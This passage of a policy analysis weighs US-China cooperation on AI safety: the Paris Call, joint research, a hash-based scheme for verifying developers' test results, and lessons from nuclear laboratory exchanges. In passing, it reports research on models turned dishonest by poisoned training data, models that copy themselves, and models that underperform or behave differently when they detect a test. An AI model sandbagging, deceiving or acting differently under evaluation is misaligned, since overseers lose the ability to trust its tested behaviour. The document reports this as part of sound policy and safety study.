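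Another objection is that China would dilute the network's standards. Chinese evaluations often cover content that the government considers politically harmful as well as dangers such as chemical weapons, and Beijing might want international tests to do the same. China could also obstruct other members, as it has in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which also works by consensus and where China has opposed India's admission since 2016. On the other hand, China's record in SC 42 looks cooperative, with no objections at the October 2024 meeting, and most of the standards it has led there concern technical subjects such as data quality. But that committee handles few questions as politically sensitive as the safety of a particular country's models.

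The opposite concern is that these groups don't bind their members. If members can ignore the guidance, joining would burden China very little, but it would also do little to make other countries safer. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, has the same weakness. Its signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive results in a standard format. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

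The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) as signatories. It says the list remained open. A version published the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. Neither China nor the United States signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. Google and Meta did not sign either, and neither list includes a Chinese company.

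The text would require few concessions from Beijing. It even calls on developers to preserve the benefits of open-weight models while addressing the removal of their safeguards. But it also recognises the safety-institute network's role in making test methods comparable. China is outside the network, so by signing it would endorse a process in which it has no vote. France would therefore have a better chance of getting China's signature if the network's members also offered China a seat.

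## Would Chinese scientists and labs value joint AI safety research?

Chinese and American scientists can study AI safety together without either government having to let the other join an institution. Many Chinese scientists want to, and some already do. But scientists cannot make commitments for their government, so offering joint research differs from offering a licence to buy chips. It may be more likely to change Beijing's view of its own interests than to win a concession in return.

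### Who would gain?

Scientists have the most obvious reasons to take part, since they would gain co-authors, invitations and a reputation abroad. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author.

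Senior Chinese scientists also help set the international research agenda. The steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) has 14 members, four of whom work at Chinese universities or laboratories. The four include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, both leading figures in China's AI safety association, and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. All the contributors took part as individuals, so their agreement does not commit their employers.

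Chinese companies could gain methods others have already tested, and perhaps more trust from foreign customers. They publish most of their models openly, and MacCarthy and Schonander describe the security of open models as an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from collaboration. A safeguard that users could not remove would be more useful to Alibaba or Moonshot AI than to an American company that keeps its models on its own servers. But there is little sign that Chinese companies are asking for such help, and several leading ones do not even report safety results.

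Through joint research, the Chinese government would learn about dangers it might have missed and about how Americans work. Knowledge of dangers has served it well in other industries. In an interview with the research funder Schmidt Sciences, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding called China's safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power "remarkable" and said it often leads the world.

The second kind is closer to intelligence gathering. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, who values talks because they show Americans where Chinese AI is going and where it is vulnerable. Chinese officials can reason the same way about American AI. Both governments therefore have a motive to allow exchanges and a reason to suspect the people the other side sends.

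### Tests in Shanghai and proposals from Beijing

Chinese researchers would bring experience to joint safety research. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a risk assessment covering seven dangers, including hacking, biological weapons and models that copy themselves. A Tsinghua University web page describes the work as "adopted by international AI safety institutions". The page doesn't name the institutions, but the claim suggests that recognition abroad has some value in China.

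Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment in February, testing eight Chinese models and five American ones. The models could solve hacking puzzles of low or medium difficulty but failed those that needed long planning, and they seldom recovered from a mistake. In tests of deception, making 1 to 5% of the training data misleading was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. The lab also tried remedies. One kind of training achieved a reduction of up to 62% in how far persuasion shifted a model's opinions, but reminding AI agents to be safe gave only superficial protection as the agents built up their own memories and tools.

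The lab is already skilled at testing models, so an American offer to teach it how is worth less. Most safety research is also public, so A in the earlier test is high. Joint work would add what papers leave out, such as practical experience and access to unreleased models. Access is harder to get than experience. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

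Around the Beijing summit in May 2026, several Chinese experts said what they wanted. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises their articles. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, thought a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and proposed four narrower projects:

- technical exchanges on how to evaluate the safety of AI
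- exercises, held jointly or in parallel, in which each side rehearses its response to an AI emergency
- talks on terminology and on how each side classifies risks
- a way to communicate about AI incidents, since one side could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack

Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposes building on the 2024 understanding that humans must control nuclear weapons. He wants to extend it to Britain, France and Russia, and to have the United States and China work out in detail how to assess and control the risks of AI in nuclear command. He also wants the two countries to assess non-military dangers, such as terrorists using AI or people losing control of AI agents.

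According to the newsletter's summaries, neither scholar asks for chips or money in return. Both present the work as useful to each country in itself. That makes the projects easier to start, but it also suggests Beijing would not see them as an American favour it had to repay.

### Which research is safe to share?

Safety research can strengthen a rival. For example, developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it both safer and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues therefore judge possible projects in four areas of research by four risks: the work could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal other secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm.

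| Area | Why work together | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Each side trusts tools it helped to build | A partner hides a backdoor or learns about the other's hardware | Less challenging |
| Protocols and good practice | The work mostly writes down what both sides know | Governments or companies bend the rules in their own favour | Less challenging |
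| Shared computers and software | Lower costs and compatible results | A partner uses them to build something harmful | More challenging |
| Evaluations of models | Each side can use the other's results | Techniques that draw out a model's full ability also improve it | More challenging |

The risk also varies within each area. Joint tests for false or biased answers reveal little, while joint tests of hacking ability could expose each side's methods. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step" as a technique that helps both testers and developers. Adding it to a question made models much better at many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products. Bucknall and colleagues also think that studying the systems that monitor a model is less risky than studying the model itself.

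These are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave out the specific benefits of each area. Their analysis can therefore show what Washington might safely offer, but not what China would want. The two differ, since Xiao first asked for exchanges on evaluation, which is in the riskier half of the table. Cai Cuihong's condition of reciprocity also covers evaluation methods. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) proposes avoiding technical cooperation altogether and concentrating on risk management protocols and incident reporting, which would satisfy only the second half of Xiao's list.

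### Proving that a company ran its tests

A verification project could meet some of the Chinese demand at less risk. Suppose that a Chinese developer has promised to test each open-weight model before release, and that outsiders want to know whether it reported the results honestly. Researchers from both countries could design a check like this:

1. Before the test, the developer publishes a hash of the model. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string.
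2. The developer runs 10,000 agreed tasks and publishes a hash of the answers, so that it cannot alter them later.
3. Inspectors choose 200 tasks at random and run them again on the developer's own computers, without taking a copy of the model.
4. When the developer releases the model, anyone can calculate its hash and confirm that it is the one the inspectors saw.

If the developer had falsified 2% of the answers, the chance that the inspectors' sample would include at least one of them is

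1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

so a fairly small sample would usually expose the fraud. The researchers would have to solve some practical problems first. A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so both sides would need to agree on settings that make its answers repeatable. The check also cannot reveal a second model that the developer never declared, or one that performs badly on purpose during tests.

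The project does fairly well on the four risks. It confirms a result the developer already has, so it should not make any model more capable. Using public tasks would avoid revealing secret attack methods, although developers can train for a public test. The inspectors might learn something about the data centre, but the developer could limit this by deciding what they see. A partner might also hide a flaw in the checking software. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying rewards to people who find faults.

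Beijing could use the same method on American companies to get the proof of good conduct that the state-linked account Yuyuantantian demanded, which it could not get from a lecture on American testing methods.

### Fusion, warhead locks and weapons laboratories

China has often joined large scientific projects as a contributor. In 2006 it signed the agreement to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, along with the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Europe covers almost half of the construction costs and the other six members about 9% each, mostly by supplying components. All seven share the results. China therefore takes part on the same terms as the United States, which suits a government that dislikes being treated as a recipient.

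A joint AI safety laboratory could copy this arrangement, but ITER is a poor model for trading benefits for restraint, because its members promise money, parts and knowledge but remain free to build their own fusion machines, as China does. Bucknall and colleagues also note that the project is nine years behind schedule and that private companies may overtake it.

Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) examines a case closer to AI safety, in which the United States considered giving rivals technology to make their nuclear weapons safer. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized detonation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. According to Hatz, Ding finds that sharing more complex technology requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because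 each side risks exposing secrets.

Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, returned from a visit to China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s with a Chinese request for the same locks. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the NPT did not allow it. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues thought China might have received help with the locks from Russia instead.

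Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the laboratory exchanges with China. Chinese physicists toured Los Alamos in 1978, and five scientists from China's weapons programme visited in 1988. In 1994 the Clinton administration approved a formal programme. China's weapons academy had suggested eight subjects, most of them in basic or applied science, such as lasers, shock waves and computational physics, but the State Department limited the work to nonproliferation and the security of nuclear material.

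Hu Side, who ran the academy, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on nuclear security and related subjects. He wanted to collaborate on basic science, partly because it would improve China's research at less expense. But Washington had offered to work on the subjects it cared about most, much as RAND would now offer protocols to Chinese experts who ask about evaluation.

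Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides met in Beijing to demonstrate a system for guarding and counting nuclear material. The next year a House committee published the Cox Report, which concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads. American officials and members of Congress discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories.

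A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that espionage had probably helped China's weapons programme. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it saw possible value in scientific contacts. A single scandal was enough to end the exchanges, although Hecker, who helped create them and defends them, says nobody has proved that the spying took place at Los Alamos.

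When the Bush administration tried to revive the exchanges, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the American official in charge of the nuclear laboratories, could get Washington to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and Qian would not give way. Hu explained that many Chinese people had believed the Cox Report, and that the country's weapons pioneers were hurt that even friends and relatives seemed to think their work was copied. They cared more about their reputation than about resuming the exchanges.

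They could also refuse without losing much. The academy had been working with Russian weapons laboratories since the early 1990s, and Hecker believes it still is. It later opened its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students by the end of 2021 and reduced the academy's need for scientists trained abroad. Hecker thinks the Chinese had come mainly to learn how American laboratories worked, rather than for particular facts about weapons. That knowledge lasts, and the United States cannot take it back.

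### Rules that keep researchers apart

The main agreement on scientific cooperation between the US and Chinese governments now leaves out AI. They have renewed it many times since first signing it in 1979, but the five-year extension of December 2024 covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies. The agreement governs work between government agencies, so universities can still collaborate without it, but an American agency has no obvious basis in it for a joint AI safety programme with a Chinese ministry.

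American rules also restrict researchers and funding. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars many Chinese graduate students and researchers whose institutions have ties to the military. Since 2022 federal law has denied research grants to scientists who take part in certain foreign recruitment programmes. *Containment Breach*, a recent congressional report, accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit its research, and Hecker likens it to the Cox Report. An American scientist may reasonably decide not to work with a Chinese co-author because of the risk of being investigated.

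China also restricts cooperation. Companies need official approval to send abroad any data the government considers important, which could include records of a serious AI incident. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Travel restrictions had earlier affected nuclear scientists too. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) reviews Stanford University's work with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020. The workshops took place at Stanford's centre in Beijing because China had tightened foreign travel.

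The president could remove some of the American obstacles without Congress, for instance by exempting AI safety researchers from the 2020 proclamation. The United States would give up little by granting visas to these researchers. The visas would appeal more to Chinese scientists than to their government, which prefers its best researchers to stay at home.

### Can research access buy a commitment?

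The nuclear exchanges did not bring about China's main promise of the period, which was to stop testing nuclear weapons. In March 1994 a vice president of the weapons academy told Hecker that China would certainly sign the test ban treaty, after a few more tests. China exploded a device on 7 October 1994, during the week that Hecker and four colleagues were visiting the academy. It signed the treaty in September 1996, before the joint projects began.

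The exchanges had more effect on people. Sun Zuxun, a physicist who had spent a year at Los Alamos, led a group of specialists who trained in American laboratories. The group then laid the foundations of China's system for tracking civilian nuclear material. When Hecker raised the danger of nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues said it was not a problem in China. Several visits and workshops changed their minds. Before the 2008 Olympics, American and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities that held large amounts of radioactive material.

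Joint research worked more by lowering C, the burden China saw in a commitment, than by raising V. The same could happen with AI. If a Chinese laboratory showed how attackers could use an open model against Chinese hospitals, withholding such models would look less like a favour to Washington. In the low-trust case described earlier, the near-peer would have accepted the offer if C had been somewhat lower. Research might lower C by that much without the United States offering anything more.

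Research access would give China only a weak incentive to make commitments in return. Suppose a joint programme is worth 25 points to China, but China could get 15 of them from published papers and its own laboratories. If there is a 20% chance that another scandal ends the programme, the expected gain is 8 points (0.8 × 10). That might be enough for China to accept a light duty, such as sharing the results of joint tests, but not to promise to withhold leading models.

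Building expertise also takes time, and the experts may not be able to use it to change policy. Hecker cites a 2020 review by Brad Roberts, which found that unofficial nuclear dialogues improved each side's understanding of the other but produced no lasting change in policy. In 1994 the physicist Yang Fujia, who had arranged many of the early contacts, advised Hecker to approach the academy as a scientist or the government as an official, with "no mixing". Under that rule, scientists could agree on a research project, but only officials could agree to limits.

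Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes a similar point about AI in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He wants an official dialogue, even if it is limited at first, because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top". At the same event, Matt Sheehan suggested topics for technical exchange that would not require binding promises, such as how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Shanghai AI Lab already studies the related problem of models that hide their abilities from evaluators.

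Contacts between experts can at least survive when official ones fail. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports that rivalry has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security (NTI 2026). Yet in July 2026 specialists from both countries met at the training centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier. RAND draws a similar lesson from the warhead locks, where earlier contact between experts helped make later cooperation possible. If Washington and Beijing ever negotiate limits on AI, they will need people who already know how the other side tests its models.
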